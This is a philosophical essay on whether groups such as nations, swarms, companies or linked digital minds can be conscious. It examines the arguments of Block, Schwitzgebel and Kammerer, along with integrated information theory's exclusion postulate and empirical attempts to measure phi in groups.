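Block's argument depends on the absurdity of a conscious nation, so it matters who finds it absurd and why. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose study List cited, asked people to rate sentences about an invented company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that five of the sentences ascribed states that philosophers usually think involve experience, such as great joy or excruciating pain. Their average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Another five ascribed states such as believing, wanting and intending, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6.

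In a further experiment, the word "feeling" seemed to make the difference. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Sentences about being upset scored 5.3 without "feeling" and 1.9 with it. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they refuse to apply it to companies because of what companies are made of. They also asked whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for the company. Since a chair is physically very different from a human, they suggested that people may object specifically to agents made of other agents.

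Sytsma and Machery point out that companies also can't behave in most of the ways people show their feelings. They gave students at the University of Pittsburgh sentences about a company's behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, "Acme Corporation has insomnia" scored 2.0, and a sentence about the company eating a burrito with hot sauce scored 1.2. Someone with no concept of phenomenal consciousness might therefore find it odd to call a company depressed, just because companies can't show signs of depression such as insomnia.

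The sentences with and without "feeling" were also badly matched. The company was "upset about the court's recent ruling" in the sentence without "feeling", but just "feeling upset" in the one with it. When Sytsma and Machery moved the extra words to the other sentence, the pattern reversed. "Feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 3.9 and plain "upset" scored 3.0, with a similar but smaller gap for regret, though neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison isn't fair either, since "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a complete sentence.

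Their last experiment was better controlled. They had 48 students read about a stockbroker who describes depression as slowing down after a setback to rethink. He says Acme is in this state, then tells investors either that it "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0. The sample was small, but it had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a large effect.

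In *Scientific American*, Knobe reports later research in which people gave the same pattern of answers about God as about the Google Corporation. This makes it less likely that people are reacting to the fact that the company is made of agents, since most believers don't think God is made of human beings. Schwitzgebel found the research on popular opinion less clear-cut than he had expected.

Even if the original results had held up, we could have learned little from them about Block's nation. The nation has a body that winces and screams and can pass for you for an hour. A company has no such body, so people who find the idea of a depressed company odd might react quite differently to the nation.

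### Putnam's rule and the tiny pilots

A functionalist who wants to deny that swarms are conscious can add a rule that nothing with conscious parts is itself conscious. Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, added such a rule for pain in the 1960s, in the article where he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are separately capable of feeling it, in order to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain feelers".

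This is an anti-nesting principle, and Putnam gave no argument for it. Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam never explained why it would be absurd for a real swarm to feel pain, let alone a swarm of some species that might yet evolve. The exception is especially awkward for a functionalist, because if pain is whatever plays a certain role, it shouldn't matter what else goes on inside the parts that play it.

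Block calls the stipulation ad hoc and shows how hard it is to word. If it rules out only things made entirely of sentient parts, it doesn't apply to the nation, since the artificial body isn't sentient. If it rules out anything with a sentient part, it implies that a pregnant woman can't feel pain. A more careful version would rule out only things whose sentient parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

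Against this version, Block imagines a region of space where matter is infinitely divisible, inhabited by people much smaller than our electrons. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that, together, the ships behave just like oxygen, carbon and other elements. Suppose you settle there, breathing air and eating plants made of these ships. Since your body constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, after a few years you consist mostly of tiny ships with crews. Block thinks you would feel pain exactly as before, because your synapses would still work the same way.

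So Block accepts that a conscious being could be made of other conscious beings, though he doubts that the nation of China would be one. He explains that the tiny pilots change your physics only at a level far below anything that psychology or neuroscience studies, whereas the nation has neither your psychology nor your neurophysiology. He thinks the answer depends on how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. If he is right, a composite mind might be conscious under some arrangements of its members but not others.

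Later writers imagine tiny conscious organisms entering your brain, each taking over the job of one neuron or part of one. Under Putnam's rule, a single organism could make you unconscious while you went on talking about your experiences as usual. Schwitzgebel raises a similar objection to the exclusion postulate, which he thinks could make every voter in a large and complicated enough election lose consciousness.

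### From antheads to the United States

Schwitzgebel's own example of a conscious being made of simpler ones is the Antarean antheads, aliens whose brains are swarms of insects. Each mammoth-like body holds ten million insects, each a fraction of a millimetre long. The insects interact so efficiently that one can respond to the effects of another's individual nerve impulses. Antheads take about ten times as long to think as we do. In the story, they visit Earth, learn our language, take jobs, marry and develop a great appreciation of Shakespeare, although no individual insect knows who Shakespeare was. Sometimes the insects leave the body and march to a new one, and afterwards the anthead remembers what it was thinking on the way.

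The antheads evolved, so Block's point about imitation doesn't apply to them. Anyone who denies that they are conscious has to explain why conversation, art and a long evolutionary history are evidence of consciousness in us but not in them. Schwitzgebel is addressing materialists, who hold that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised, and he thinks most of them would accept conscious aliens. The example doesn't prove that antheads are possible, because he stipulates that ten million insects could produce all this behaviour. But he seems right that standard materialist views of thinking don't rule it out.

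Schwitzgebel then asks materialists to accept conscious beings whose parts are far apart. His example is the supersquid, an intelligent sea creature whose brain is spread through a thousand tentacles. The tentacles can detach and swim off while light signals keep its thinking fully integrated. If supersquids are conscious, gaps between a being's parts don't prevent consciousness. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so a creature needn't be very intelligent to be conscious. A spread-out group with the intelligence of a rabbit should then be a candidate for consciousness, and he thinks the United States is at least that intelligent.

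Part of the argument compares the information that passes between people in the United States with the connections between neurons in a brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. The United States had about 3 × 10^8 people when Schwitzgebel was writing, and a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. Most of what Americans see, such as streets, screens and faces, comes from other people. If just 1/300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as communication between people, the total is 3 × 10^8 × 10^8 ÷ 300, or 10^14, which matches the number of connections in the brain.

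This comparison is loose. Nobody has measured the 1/300 fraction, and a wall probably communicates little to the people who walk past it, even if somebody chose the paint. Neighbouring cells in the eye also tend to receive similar light, so the number of cells stimulated overstates how much information arrives. Schwitzgebel concedes that attention filters out nearly all of this information, but says much the same is true of signals between neurons. He also doesn't need the numbers to match, because a mouse has fewer than 10^8 neurons and is probably conscious.

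Schwitzgebel thinks that a conscious system must use its information to pursue goals and monitor itself, and that the United States does both. Transferring a lot of information isn't enough, since a huge computer download presumably produces no consciousness. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 through many branches of government and the wider population. Its army steers around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its people, and its State Department announces its position on foreign affairs. It also has a long history of dealing with its environment, which some theories require before a system's states can mean anything. Schwitzgebel doesn't think a country has to be a living organism to be conscious, since androids or brains in vats might be conscious too. He adds that countries do reproduce in a way, since the United States split off from Great Britain.

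Schwitzgebel's argument may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or a warning against trying to build a theory of every possible mind. He doesn't claim that it is a proof. He considered the theories of Fred Dretske, Daniel Dennett, Nicholas Humphrey and Giulio Tononi, and thought that all four implied a conscious United States, but all four theorists disagreed. Materialists can avoid the conclusion by claiming that only creatures with language or only creatures with neurons are conscious, but the United States issues statements, and a neuron requirement would exclude the antheads.

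### Speed, borrowed meanings and usefulness

The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on fast, high-bandwidth synchrony among neurons, which would explain why it stays inside the head even if some thinking involves notebooks and other tools. If all consciousness requires this kind of synchrony, a country isn't conscious, because it lacks it. Schwitzgebel replies by imagining planet-sized aliens whose mental processes take hours to exchange signals. If they behaved much as we do, he thinks we would need a principled reason to call them unconscious, and a difference in speed doesn't seem to be one. Clark may still be right about animals on Earth. His condition would also do little to exclude the thousand linked digital minds at the higher settings of the dial, where each has immediate access to the internal states of the rest. Excluding them because they aren't made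 of neurons would require a further argument that only neurons can have the right kind of synchrony.

In correspondence with Schwitzgebel, Dretske objected that a conscious being needs natural representations, and that those of the United States are conventional because they depend on the conscious states of others. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, represents the temperature only because people use it that way. Schwitzgebel answers that the people who use a thermometer are outside it, but the people of the United States are parts of it. He sees no reason to say that a thing's meanings come from outside it when they arise from the activity of its own parts.

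This answer seems right for countries, which nobody designed as a whole. It works less well for Block's nation, where officials assign everyone a role in an imitation of somebody else. For a digital group, Dretske's objection would have some force if outside engineers decided what every signal between the thousand minds stood for, but much less if the minds developed their own signals while working together.

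Dennett, also in correspondence, suggested that calling the United States conscious is more misleading than false. He thought the word invites bad comparisons because the country's behaviour is poorer than ours and its structure is very different. Schwitzgebel replies that the United States probably does more things than any individual, and that we can call it conscious without assuming that its anger is like ours, with blood rushing to the head. He declines to guess what, if anything, a country feels when it enforces an embargo. Dennett's advice may be good for everyday speech, but if there is a fact about whether the whole country feels anything, the usefulness of the word doesn't settle it.

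### Kammerer's exception

François Kammerer tried to find an anti-nesting principle that excludes the United States without excluding antheads. In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (Kammerer 2015), he presents it as an exception that one can add to any theory on which a system's organisation determines its conscious states. Suppose that a whole, W, has a functional property P, and that having P is normally enough for having a conscious state S. Kammerer's principle is that W nevertheless lacks S if at least one part of W plays a role in its organisation that meets both of these conditions:

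- **Condition A:** Playing the role requires the part to have conscious mental states that represent W, such as beliefs or desires about what W is, does or should do.
- **Condition B:** If no part of W played a role of this kind, W would no longer have P, or any other functional property that is enough for S.

Put more simply, a whole isn't conscious if it behaves like a conscious being only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it. The antheads pass this test, since their insects have no thoughts about the mammoth and neurons could do the insects' jobs. The test also wouldn't rule you out if you had the organisms in your brain, even if they knew all about you, because an ordinary neuron could replace any of them. The United States fails because its citizens have conscious thoughts about it, and Kammerer argues that without those thoughts it couldn't do the complicated things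 that made it look conscious.

The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. Suppose the organisms in your brain are brilliant mathematicians and make your mouth discuss a theorem far beyond human understanding. Kammerer says you would keep your ordinary experiences and hear yourself talking, but have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. This seems plausible, since the understanding belongs to the organisms.

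Kammerer supports the principle on grounds of simplicity. We shouldn't ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of others already explain its behaviour, which is why nobody thinks a puppet is conscious when a person is working it.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has encountered, and makes three replies. First, he says it doesn't refute his main point. He picked the United States only as the most plausible example, and Kammerer's principle allows other groups of people to be conscious if they don't depend on thoughts about the group. It may even allow the United States to be conscious, because Schwitzgebel uses the name for a scattered object made of people and perhaps their computers and roads, and it isn't clear that citizens have this object in mind when they think about their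 country.

He also argues that the principle makes a group's experience depend on its members' moods. Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds that let it see part of an ocean trench. On Monday, he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday, he learns about it and carries on as before. On Wednesday, he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. His thoughts about the group are now necessary for him to do his job, so Condition A seems to apply, and the group stops consciously seeing the trench. On Thursday, he cheers up and the group's experience returns. The group's behaviour and its processing of the feeds stay the same all week.

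Kammerer could say that the job never required such thoughts, since Leo managed without them on Monday. But Schwitzgebel thinks this stricter reading of "required" would make Condition A almost impossible to meet. Kammerer already accepts that a complex system can behave in the right way without being conscious. If so, we could replace every American with a non-conscious substitute who behaves identically, and no citizen's conscious thoughts would be strictly necessary for anything the country does. Kammerer needs a reading between the looser and stricter ones, and it is hard to see how he could choose one without seeming arbitrary.

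The last reply concerns simplicity. Cells and molecules arguably explain human behaviour, so a rule against unnecessary ascriptions of consciousness might count against human consciousness too. If the rule applies only to groups, it looks made up to exclude them. Group explanations can also be simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at one place because it offered the clearest route to the capital is far shorter than describing every soldier's motives. This is a good reply to the general rule, but the puppet example is still somewhat persuasive, because hardly anyone wants to add a second mind when a single person's thoughts explain everything a puppet does.

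Under Kammerer's principle, what the thousand digital minds know about their group could matter more than how closely they are linked. If they are conscious and cooperate by thinking about what the group should do, the states that depend on this thinking don't belong to a conscious whole. The whole might be conscious if they contribute without thinking about the group. Riedl instructed his agents to "complement the group", which is the first kind of cooperation. So if language-model agents were conscious, the prompt that made his groups look most collective could also count against the groups themselves having experiences.

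### When the members are too clever

Chalmers suggested another objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. Perhaps the United States isn't conscious because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people, and only to a small extent from the relations between them. To illustrate this, Schwitzgebel imagines a two-seater anthead, with two little people in its hump instead of ten million insects. They steer it, talking constantly. If the mammoth says something perceptive about Shakespeare, it is because one of the two people has read Shakespeare, and there seems to be no reason to believe that the mammoth is a third reader.

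Schwitzgebel says that ruling out a conscious United States in this way would require showing that none of its complex abilities come largely from relations between people, which is a risky claim about a country of 300 million. It would also require showing that no conscious being could owe its abilities largely to its subsystems, and ordinary animals make this doubtful. A rabbit's visual system may quickly detect a snake almost entirely on its own, then pass the result to the rest of the rabbit. "Global workspace" theories of consciousness hold that specialised subsystems do most of the brain's work and compete to have their results broadcast to all the others. Schwitzgebel adds that two people exchanging words are very different from millions exchanging huge amounts of information, so what we think about the two-seater may not apply to the United States.

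The comparison with the rabbit is weaker when the parts are minds. A rabbit's visual system can detect a snake, but it couldn't control the whole animal by itself. Each of the thousand digital minds can already plan, converse and form opinions without the others, so if the group designs a good bridge, it is always possible that one member designed it and the rest approved. The more capable the members are, the more of the group's success their individual abilities can explain, and the less reason there is to credit the group with a mind of its own. An anthead's love of Shakespeare can't be explained this way, because no insect is capable of it.

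Kammerer thinks his principle preserves what is right in Chalmers's suggestion. The subsystems in a global workspace aren't supposed to have any conscious thoughts about the person they belong to, so they don't threaten that person's consciousness, while citizens do have thoughts about their country. But a group could avoid Kammerer's objection and still face Chalmers's. A thousand brilliant minds that had never heard of their group might satisfy Kammerer's principle and still supply nearly all of the group's intelligence themselves.

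One could test this by cutting the link and seeing which abilities remain. If the link carried only text messages, a single member could probably do much of what the group does, only more slowly. At higher settings, a plan might form from fragments in hundreds of minds, none of which could have produced it alone or even followed all of it. If the group could no longer make such plans without the link, that ability would depend on the relations between members, and Chalmers's objection would lose much of its force. The test would show where the group's abilities come from, but it would leave open whether the group has experiences.

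Designers could also give intelligent minds simple tasks. Block's citizens are complete human beings, but each follows a single rule, so any intelligence the artificial body shows is not theirs. Schwitzgebel says that the antheads' insects could have human intelligence without affecting his argument, as long as the anthead's behaviour emerged in roughly the same way. If the thousand minds worked like this, their intelligence would not stop us from crediting the whole with intelligence of its own, but it would also contribute nothing, and a thousand simple programs could do the same work.

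## Integrated information and the rule that only one level is conscious

Under integrated information theory, whether a thousand linked minds form a conscious whole depends on how strongly the system's physical parts constrain one another, regardless of what the system achieves. A functionalist would look instead at what the minds do for one another. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and the current version, 4.0, dates from 2023. The theory implies that two conscious minds could join into one, but that a conscious whole can never have conscious parts.

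### From experience to physical systems

Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it, whereas most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and ask how it produces experience. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) take it as given that experience exists, then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They call these properties axioms and match each one with a requirement on physical systems, which they call a postulate.

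| | Every experience | Its physical basis must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself, from within | have causal power over itself |
| Information | is this particular experience | be in a particular state, with a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | is one whole | have causal power as a whole that separate parts would lack |
| Exclusion | contains what it contains, no less and no more | be one definite set of parts |
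| Composition | has a structure | have subsets with causal powers that can overlap |

When you look at a bedroom, for example, you see its left and right sides together, and nobody could split that experience into a left half for you and a right half for someone else. Your view also has a border, because it includes both sides of the room but not what is behind your head.

A system has causal power over itself if its previous state affected its present state and its present state affects its next one. In principle, one could measure this power by putting the system's parts into every possible state and recording what follows. Behaviour is a poor guide to it. Tononi and Koch (2014) explain in *Consciousness* that a network whose signals only run forward from input to output has no power over itself, even if it responds to every input exactly as a conscious network with feedback would. They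 also expect a digital computer running a faithful simulation of your brain to experience next to nothing. The thousand digital minds would therefore need unusual hardware to count as conscious on this theory, and this section assumes for now that they have it.

Philosophers have mostly attacked the step from axioms to postulates. Someone can agree that every experience is unified without agreeing that its physical basis must be unified in the exact mathematical sense the theory specifies. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, points out that even if this objection succeeds, the theory keeps whatever support it gets from experiments.

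### Finding phi in three lamps

Phi, or integrated information, measures how much of its power over itself a system loses when it is cut into parts. Suppose three lamps, all currently on, update together once a second. Lamps A and C each take B's previous state, and B takes A's previous state.

1. Choose a set of parts to test, such as A and B, and treat everything else as background.
2. Measure the set's power over itself. If A and B had started in random states, both would be on a second later one time in four. Since both are on now, both will certainly be on next. The gain is log₂(1 ÷ ¼), or 2 bits. The same holds looking back, because both must have been on a second ago.
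3. Cut the set, which means replacing the signal in a wire with random noise. Without the signal from A, lamp B comes on only half the time, so the chance that both are on falls from 1 to ½. That is a loss of 1 bit. Cutting the wire from B to A also loses 1 bit, and cutting both wires loses 2.
4. Find the cut that matters least. Its cost is the set's phi, here 1 bit.
5. Repeat this for every other set. A single lamp has no wire to itself, so its phi is 0. The set of all three lamps also has a phi of 0, because C sends nothing back, and a cut that blocks signals from C to the others changes nothing.

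A and B therefore have the most phi, and the theory calls such a set a complex. Unlike this simplified calculation, the full theory weights each loss by a probability, corrects for the size of the cut, and also tests coarser units and longer time steps. Tononi and Boly illustrate the full theory with a three-unit network in which two units again form the complex.

Step 4 follows the "principle of minimal existence", that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". A system is therefore only as integrated as the weakest connection between its parts. If each lamp copied its own previous state, the pair would still completely determine its next state, with the same 2 bits of information, but it would have no integration because cutting it in two would lose nothing.

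Once the complex is known, the next step is to work out the causes and effects of each of its subsets and how they overlap. The theory identifies the experience with the resulting structure, and the amount of consciousness with a second quantity, capital phi, which adds up the contributions of all the parts of this structure. A complex of n on-off units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 contributing subsets and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 overlaps between them. That is 3 and 7 for two lamps, but 31 and more than two billion for five. Nobody can calculate this sum for a brain, so claims about the phi of brains, companies or countries rest on general features of their wiring.

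### Why the larger system loses

If lamp A copies C instead of B one time in a hundred, the three lamps form a single system, because any cut loses some information. The least damaging cut loses only about 0.007 bits, though, while A and B by themselves still have nearly 1 bit of phi. Under the exclusion postulate, a set is conscious only if it has more phi than every set that overlaps it, so the pair qualifies and the trio does not.

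Tononi and Koch give a larger example, calculated with an earlier version of the theory, in which five small systems interact to form a bigger one. Each small system has a phi of 0.19, while the bigger one has only 0.03. According to the theory, the five small systems therefore each have a very simple consciousness, and the bigger system has none. Tononi and Koch reach the same conclusion about two people in conversation, and about William James's twelve men who are each given one word. Two people talking form a system with some phi, but far less than either brain has, so there is nothing it is like to be the pair.

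The bigger system's phi is low but not zero. Without the exclusion postulate, a sixth, fainter consciousness would exist alongside the other five, so the case against composite minds depends heavily on that rule.

Tononi and Koch support this rule with the axiom that experience is definite. When you see your bedroom, you don't have a second experience of it without its colours, or another that includes sounds you aren't hearing. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, accepts that each experience is definite but denies that this rules out others. Several people watching the same scene each have a definite experience of it, and a group that included them might have one too. Kramer seems to be right, because something with definite borders can lie inside something else with definite borders, as Bavaria lies inside Germany. You can tell by introspection where your own experience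 stops, but not whether you are part of something else that has experiences.

Tononi and Koch also argue that nested complexes would count the same causes twice. If lamp A's effect on lamp B already belongs to the pair, it shouldn't count again as part of what the trio does. Kramer compares this to a well-known argument that mental causes are redundant because physical causes are already sufficient. We accept that a baseball broke a window even though its particles broke it too. A defender of exclusion could answer that "baseball" is just a convenient description of the particles, whereas a conscious subject exists whether or not describing it is convenient. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that there can be only one subject.

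The remaining argument is from simplicity. *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (Blackmon, 2021) quotes Tononi's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need to. One conscious system per brain is simpler than billions of overlapping ones. This is a reason to be cautious about nested minds, but it falls far short of proving that they are impossible.

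### Joining two brains

About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres carried less and less traffic, a single experience would split into two. The split would happen suddenly, when a minimal change in traffic caused the phi of the whole brain to fall below the phi of the separate halves.

They then reverse the case by imagining a device that strengthens the connection between two people's brains. If the device adds artificial nerve fibres one at a time between Ann's brain and Bob's, there are two minds at first, and each may notice growing influence from the other. The phi of the joined brains rises with every fibre until one more, which need not differ from the one before it, takes it above the phi of either brain. At that moment both minds disappear and a single "über-mind" replaces them.

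The theory therefore allows minds to fuse but not to nest or partly overlap. If someone strengthens the links between the thousand minds, the number of conscious minds might drop from a thousand to one in a single step, or it might fall in stages as closely linked clusters fuse first. It could never be a thousand and one, with the composite conscious alongside all its members. For the antheads, the aliens whose brains are swarms of conscious insects, the theory implies that either the insects or the anthead would be conscious, depending on which had more phi.

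This doesn't rule out every composite mind, because a mind need not have experiences. A thousand conscious minds could still make up a group agent that feels nothing. If the whole had the most phi, it would be conscious, and its members could still believe, plan and act without any experiences of their own. This fits Tononi and Boly's description of a complex. However complicated a unit is inside, the complex treats it as having no internal structure and being in one of two states.

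The theory also gives a definite answer to Schwitzgebel's puzzle about when two slowly joined minds become one. They do so at a particular step, whether or not anyone can identify it. Sudden changes are common in nature, such as water freezing at a particular temperature. But water behaves very differently once it freezes, whereas one extra fibre would hardly affect what Ann and Bob do, and both would presumably still answer to their own names.

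### Whether a group could have much phi

List uses the theory to argue that existing groups feel little or nothing, and part of his argument doesn't need the exclusion postulate. He works with a simplified version of phi that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out. To calculate it, one divides a system into two parts, puts one part into random states and measures how unpredictable the other becomes, then does the same with the parts swapped. Phi is low if there is some way to divide the system so that the two parts have little effect on each other, relative to the size of the smaller part.

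List gives three reasons to expect this in companies, courts and states. Departments in large organisations depend much more on their own staff than on one another, so a cut between departments changes little. Even a central body such as a board of directors, taken alone, would mostly keep working if a random process replaced some of its members, because the others would respond sensibly and the procedures are robust. His last reason is that a group owes most of its abilities to its individual members, which is close to Chalmers's suggestion about the United States. List concludes that the phi of a typical group isn't even close to that of a rat or a mouse.

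Kramer answers each reason with a different kind of group. Departments in a company may ignore one another, but a sports team can't move the ball up the field unless its players constantly adjust to each other. A tennis player whose doubles partner started moving at random would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples rely on each other to remember things, and people in a brainstorming session build on one another's ideas, so much of the thinking in these groups depends on interaction between their members.

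These examples show that List's reasons don't apply equally to all groups, but they don't show that any group has high phi. Kramer asks how much of the information relevant to a group's task comes from interaction between its members, whereas phi covers every state of the physical system, whether or not it is relevant to a task. During a point, two tennis players exchange a few glances and perhaps a shout, while billions of neurons interact in each player's head. The cut that loses the least information therefore still runs between the players, however well they play together.

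Tononi and Boly make a general point that supports List here. They say big systems hold together best as dense lattices, and a system made of modules develops "fault lines", so smaller sets inside it have more phi than the whole. A group of brains that communicate by speech is an extreme example of a modular system.

Neither List nor Kramer calculates phi for a real group. Their disagreement also matters less if exclusion is true, since a group would then need a higher phi than its members to be conscious, not just a substantial one. List presents this as a separate argument. Kramer and Schwitzgebel both reject exclusion, but List replies that Schwitzgebel's case for a conscious United States relies on a looser idea of integration than the theory's.

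List allows that a group from science fiction might have much more phi, and the thousand minds could be such a group. At the lowest setting of the dial, all his reasons apply to them. At the highest, each mind's plans depend on the internal states of hundreds of others, so any cut dividing the group would break many of these dependencies. But each member is also highly integrated internally, so it might still have more phi than the whole group.

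Kramer thinks a group's experiences, if it had any, would depend on its tasks. A company might be conscious only during working hours. A platoon in battle might see and hear through its soldiers, because they have to share this information, but it probably wouldn't feel the ground under their boots.

### Phi in work groups, on Wikipedia and on the internet

Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, tried to estimate phi for real groups. They asked how much better the state of the whole group predicts its later state than the separate parts predict theirs. They described the group's state only by whether each member was active or inactive at each moment.

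In Engel and Malone's first study, 68 groups of four people worked on tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick and solving visual puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. A group's state included only who was talking, or who had sent the latest message. For the spoken conversations, Engel and Malone compared each moment with the one two seconds later, because that delay gave the highest average phi. Groups with higher phi tended to do better across the tasks. The correlation was 0.40 for the groups that talked, 0.35 for those that typed, and 0.37 overall, so phi accounts for about 14% of the variation in performance.

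The second study covered the editors of 999 important Wikipedia articles in the 30, 60 or 90 days before each article received a new quality grade. Better articles tended to have editors with higher phi, but the rank correlations were only 0.07 to 0.13. Phi also rose with the number of editors. When Engel and Malone controlled for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor, phi was still linked to quality overall, but it no longer differed significantly between articles with the highest and lowest grades.

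Some of these articles had hundreds of editors, which made it impossible to do the usual search for the split that loses the least information. Even 14 editors can be split into two groups in 8,191 ways. Engel and Malone therefore treated every editor as a separate part and used a formula that needs less data. In groups small enough to check, this shortcut gave higher values than the full search, though the two correlated at 0.83. When the calculation failed, as it did in about a fifth of cases, they removed the editors whose activity varied least and tried again.

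For the third study, they took one-minute samples of internet traffic, about six months apart, over six years. Each sample contained between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines, and they calculated phi for random subsets of 100. Phi rose over the six years, after they corrected for a change in the recording equipment that had lowered the figures. The rise was significant for three ways of choosing the machines, but not for choosing them completely at random, where the calculation failed at first in 67% of cases.

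Phi may therefore be a useful measure of how people work together. Engel and Malone acknowledge that simpler measures, such as how evenly the members take part, might predict performance just as well. They say their results don't prove that groups can be conscious, but they see a suggestive parallel with individual people, who also perform better when they are more conscious. The parallel is loose, because good communication would help a group solve puzzles whether or not the group felt anything.

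The studies can't show whether a group would pass the exclusion test. Testing this would require measuring the phi of the members' brains on the same scale, but a record of who is talking leaves out everything that happens inside the members. The theory also defines phi by what a system would do if someone put it into each possible state, whereas Engel and Malone could only observe what happened.

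### One vote too many

Engel and Malone dislike the exclusion postulate. They imagine a future democracy in which huge numbers of people take part in decisions through a dense online network. Under the postulate, if the network's phi exceeded that of a human brain, every citizen would suddenly become unconscious. Schwitzgebel's large and complicated election is the same kind of case. Because the rule only compares two phi values, a single extra vote could end every voter's experience, even though the voters would continue to behave as before.

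No real election comes close to this, because a vote carries little information and voters hardly affect one another while casting it. But the objection is to the rule, which has this consequence whether or not such an election ever happens. Someone who accepts the rule could reply that the result is surprising but not contradictory, like the fusion of Ann and Bob. The election seems harder to accept because each voter's brain could carry on almost as before.

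This is troubling, Mørch explains, because whether you are conscious seems to depend on you. Your surroundings can affect it, as when a room runs out of oxygen, but only by changing your brain. Having the most phi also depends on what else is around you, much as you can stop being the tallest person in a room because someone taller walks in. Philosophers call such a property extrinsic.

Her example is a grid of brains, each connected in the same way to a few neighbours. A grid of ten brains has much less phi than any one of them has alone. But the theory implies that the phi of a suitable grid keeps growing as the grid gets bigger. Perhaps the grid's phi first exceeds that of its members when somebody connects the trillionth brain. All the brains would then lose consciousness at once, even though most are too far away for any signal from the new brain to have reached them.

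Tononi replied to Mørch that real connections contain some noise, and that with any noise, adding brains eventually stops increasing phi. This may protect brains from being overtaken by a grid with more phi. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible, and that even a noisy grid could overtake conscious units with less phi than a brain. Noise might also protect digital minds less, since engineers can build digital links that correct nearly all their errors.

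Blackmon sharpens the objection with two physically identical systems. The first is part of a larger system with more phi, so under the rule it isn't conscious. The second receives exactly the same signals at the same times, but from simple devices that play them back like a recording. It has more phi than any system that overlaps it, so it is conscious, even though both systems go through the same states for the same length of time.

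Philosophers have long used the idea of a "zombie", a being physically identical to a conscious one but without experiences, though few think zombies could exist in our world. Blackmon argues that exclusion makes them possible and probably common, at least among very simple systems. If you know that you are conscious, exclusion would also let you work out, without looking, that you aren't part of anything with more phi than you have. Your unconscious duplicate would reason the same way and reach a false conclusion.

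Mørch defends the theory by replying that its rivals have a similar problem. Your brain without one of its neurons would surely be conscious by itself. If consciousness depends only on what is inside a system, and consists of nothing more than the system's physical properties, then that slightly smaller system must be conscious now, inside your head, along with billions of others like it. To avoid this conclusion, one has to accept that consciousness depends on what lies outside the system, or deny that it consists of more basic properties. Mørch suggests that the second option is best for the theory. Blackmon objects that this doesn't help with his duplicates, since they would still differ in consciousness only because of a comparison with their surroundings. He would drop exclusion and accept the many overlapping conscious systems.

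Dropping exclusion would also allow nested minds, including a faint consciousness in the pair of people talking. Even then, a system's consciousness would depend partly on its surroundings, because background conditions outside the system affect its phi, as Mørch and Blackmon both note.

### Conscious grids

Another objection to the theory, from Aaronson, is that if phi grows with the size of a grid, a big enough grid of very simple parts would be more conscious than any human being, even if it did nothing interesting. He also described a system with very high phi that does a difficult but purely mechanical calculation and shows no sign of intelligence. Tononi accepted the conclusion about grids and pointed out that the back of the cerebral cortex, where he thinks human consciousness arises, contains large grid-like structures.

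This supports his answer only weakly. The grids in the cortex belong to a living animal that also perceives and remembers, so they can't show that a grid would be conscious on its own. List avoids the problem by assuming only that high phi is necessary for rich experience. His argument about groups still works even if Aaronson is right that high phi isn't sufficient.

If Tononi is right about grids, engineers who want to build a conscious composite mind have to raise its phi and get its members to share beliefs and plans as two separate jobs. They could link the thousand minds in a way that produces enormous phi but no shared beliefs or plans, or they could build an excellent team with hardly any phi beyond that of its members.

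### The dispute over the theory's standing

The theory explains some facts about the brain well. According to Tononi and Koch, the cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it remain fully conscious. Its many small modules work largely independently, so its phi should be low. Tononi and his colleagues have also sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and recorded the electrical response, which is widespread and complicated in people who are awake but local or repetitive in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. By 2014, an index of this complexity had separated the conscious from the unconscious in every individual tested. The index isn't phi, though, and other theories that connect consciousness with widespread, varied brain activity could explain the same result.

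In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that experiments had not tested its central claims. David Chalmers, who has criticised parts of the theory, thought the label was disproportionate. The critics restated their case in the journal *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues replied there.

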